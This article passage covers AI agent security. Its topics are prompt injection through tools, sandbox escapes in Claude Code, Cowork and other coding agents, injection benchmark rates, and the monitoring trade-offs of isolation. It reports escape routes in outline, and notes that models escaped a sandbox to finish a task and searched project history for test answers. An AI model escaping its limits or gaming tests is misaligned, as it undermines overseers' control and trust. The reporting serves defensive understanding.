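Tools that run on someone else's server create a related problem. Anthropic points out that the operator can change the tool after the user has approved it, whereas a user can inspect a program on their own computer and keep using the same version. Moltbook's remotely hosted instruction files have the same weakness. Anthropic suggests trying unfamiliar tools with fake data first.

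A trusted tool can also return hostile text. A GitHub connector free of malware may still bring a stranger's injected instructions into the context. In Claude Code and Cowork, proxies can use a small, fast model to inspect what a tool returns before Claude reads it. This takes time and misses some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to checking the logs later because a successful injection may appear there only as an ordinary, authorised request.

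### Faults in the boundary itself

In both cases, the data left by a route the software permitted. Other researchers found ways past the boundaries themselves.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three of them let a hostile project run code before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it, but it used to read the folder's settings before asking. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before processing those settings.

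Cowork's virtual machine was also weaker than Anthropic suggested in May, when it wrote that only the chosen workspace and Claude's own settings folder were visible from inside. In July, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Claude could get out of the virtual machine and read and change files elsewhere on a Mac, including stored credentials, without asking for permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports the researchers' estimate that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

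The escape combined a flaw in the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine with the way Cowork shared the Mac's files. This complicates one of Anthropic's main lessons from May, that widely used components such as virtual machines and gVisor had held up while the software it had built around them had failed. That lesson is still a good reason to use an existing sandbox rather than write a new one. But the kernel is also a widely used component, and when it failed, the file-sharing arrangement gave the intruder far too much access.

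Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix, according to The Next Web. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids this route to the user's files. People who kept running it on their own computers remained exposed unless they changed their settings.

The cloud version resembles claude.ai. Each session gets a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks all outgoing traffic. The check is more secure there than inside the virtual machine, because code that takes over the sandbox cannot change the proxy. The sandbox holds only credentials that expire within hours, and the keys for connected services never enter it. Local sessions remain only for existing desktop installations. On the Pro and Max plans, Anthropic limits them to tasks that users started on the device before 6 October 2026.

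A cloud session can still reach some of the user's files. It requests local files through the desktop application, which gives access only to folders the user has connected. An injected instruction could therefore still affect those folders, as it could in the local version.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a July report for Pillar Security, found that coding agents in four products from other companies could also get around their sandboxes, usually by writing files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran or relied on. The report lists the problems in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as fixed. Google lowered the severity of two findings in its Antigravity tool because it considered them hard to exploit. Claude Code was not among the four, but its documentation warns of a similar danger if users let sandboxed commands change files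 that other programs run.

### How well the models resist

Models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions, but they still don't do so reliably, so sandboxes still matter. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, which tests how well models resist prompt injection. Anthropic reports that on this benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting to earlier failures, the rate was between 5% and 6%.

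Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, did much worse on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse still, with rates as high as 92%. If the two sets of Claude results come from comparable tests, the success rate after 100 attempts fell more than tenfold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

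The results for repeated attempts also suggest that some targets are much harder than others. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one in 100 would succeed would be about 99% (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The actual figure was 63%, so the model probably resisted almost every attempt in some test scenarios. That resistance offers less protection on a forum, where an attacker can wait for an easier target.

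Results for newer models come from different tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures that OpenAI published on 7 October. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

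GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate and Opus 4.7's 0.1% aren't comparable, because the tests used different attacks. The same model's failure rate can also vary widely between tests. Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time against Gray Swan's strong single attacks, but in only 0.5% of attempts in the public contest that OpenClaw's developers cite. In that contest, a successful attack also had to stay hidden from the user.

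Google's newest models seem to resist many existing attacks. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one it knows of in which any attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company also reports successful attacks on leading models from every other provider it tested. The benchmark's tasks are long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, which may give an injection more chances to take effect than a short test does.

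VentureBeat compared three developers' safety disclosures for an earlier generation of models and found that only one had published attack success rates for repeated attempts. A rate for single attempts is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads a public forum every 30 minutes, though it may be enough for someone who rarely opens a hostile page.

Anthropic considers its model defences strong but argues that they can never be completely effective, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. The cases that get through require an enforced limit.

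The benchmark rates may also leave out the attacks that work best. In the staff exercise, Claude obeyed 24 times out of 25 because the request seemed to come from its user. Anthropic also reports that, with no attacker involved, its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Limits on file or network access apply whether the problem comes from an attacker, a careless user or a shortcut the model takes.

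Model defences are still useful where a hard limit would be too crude, such as in deciding what an agent may write in an email. Anthropic therefore limits the environment first and relies on the model to behave well within those limits.

### What isolation costs

Of the May designs, claude.ai was the safest but also the least capable, because Claude could not keep a workspace between sessions or work directly in a user's folders. Claude Code has that access, but some common development tools do not work inside its sandbox, so users have to run them outside it, where the sandbox does not restrict them.

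Anthropic also gave up some isolation in Cowork to make the product more reliable. Besides the agent loop, it moved local add-on programs out of the virtual machine. Some of these programs needed to work with other software on the computer, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Users and administrators now have to decide whether to trust these programs, as with any other software they install.

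Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to look for signs of an attack. The virtual machine that keeps Claude away from the rest of the computer also hides Claude's activity from this software, which detects Cowork only as a single closed process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

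Moving Cowork to the cloud did not solve this, because the work then happens on computers without the customer's security software. Anthropic states that when a cloud session opens a local file, it processes the contents on Anthropic's servers instead of leaving them on the device. The customer is better protected against an escape onto their computer but has to trust Anthropic with more of their data.

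Because of these drawbacks, no single design suits everyone. Anthropic recommends matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise. A developer may reasonably accept a lighter sandbox in return for speed, while an office worker who cannot read commands needs stricter limits.

### Memory and trust between agents

Anthropic expects two risks to grow as agents take on longer tasks and divide them among themselves. One is that injected instructions will persist, because more of what Claude reads now carries over between sessions, including saved memories, project instructions, shared folders and the working files of scheduled agents.

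Temporary containers give some protection, because deleting the container also deletes anything an attacker left inside it. But this doesn't remove anything planted in memory that the product stores elsewhere, or in a folder that the user reconnects the next day. Anthropic thinks developers will need good classifiers to check saved material at the start of each session. These classifiers would face the same difficulty as the memory defences for OpenClaw, because a planted instruction can look like a useful preference.

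The other risk arises when a separate agent reads untrusted content and reports to the main agent. The main agent may trust that report more than it would trust the original page, because the report comes from inside the same system. An attacker who influences the reading agent could then give false information more authority than it had on the page.

Treating every report from another agent as untrusted would avoid this, but would also remove much of the reason to delegate work. Trusting some agents more than others makes the system more useful, but it also gives attackers a reason to work through the trusted ones. Anthropic describes this as a trade-off and does not propose a general rule for how much agents should trust each other.
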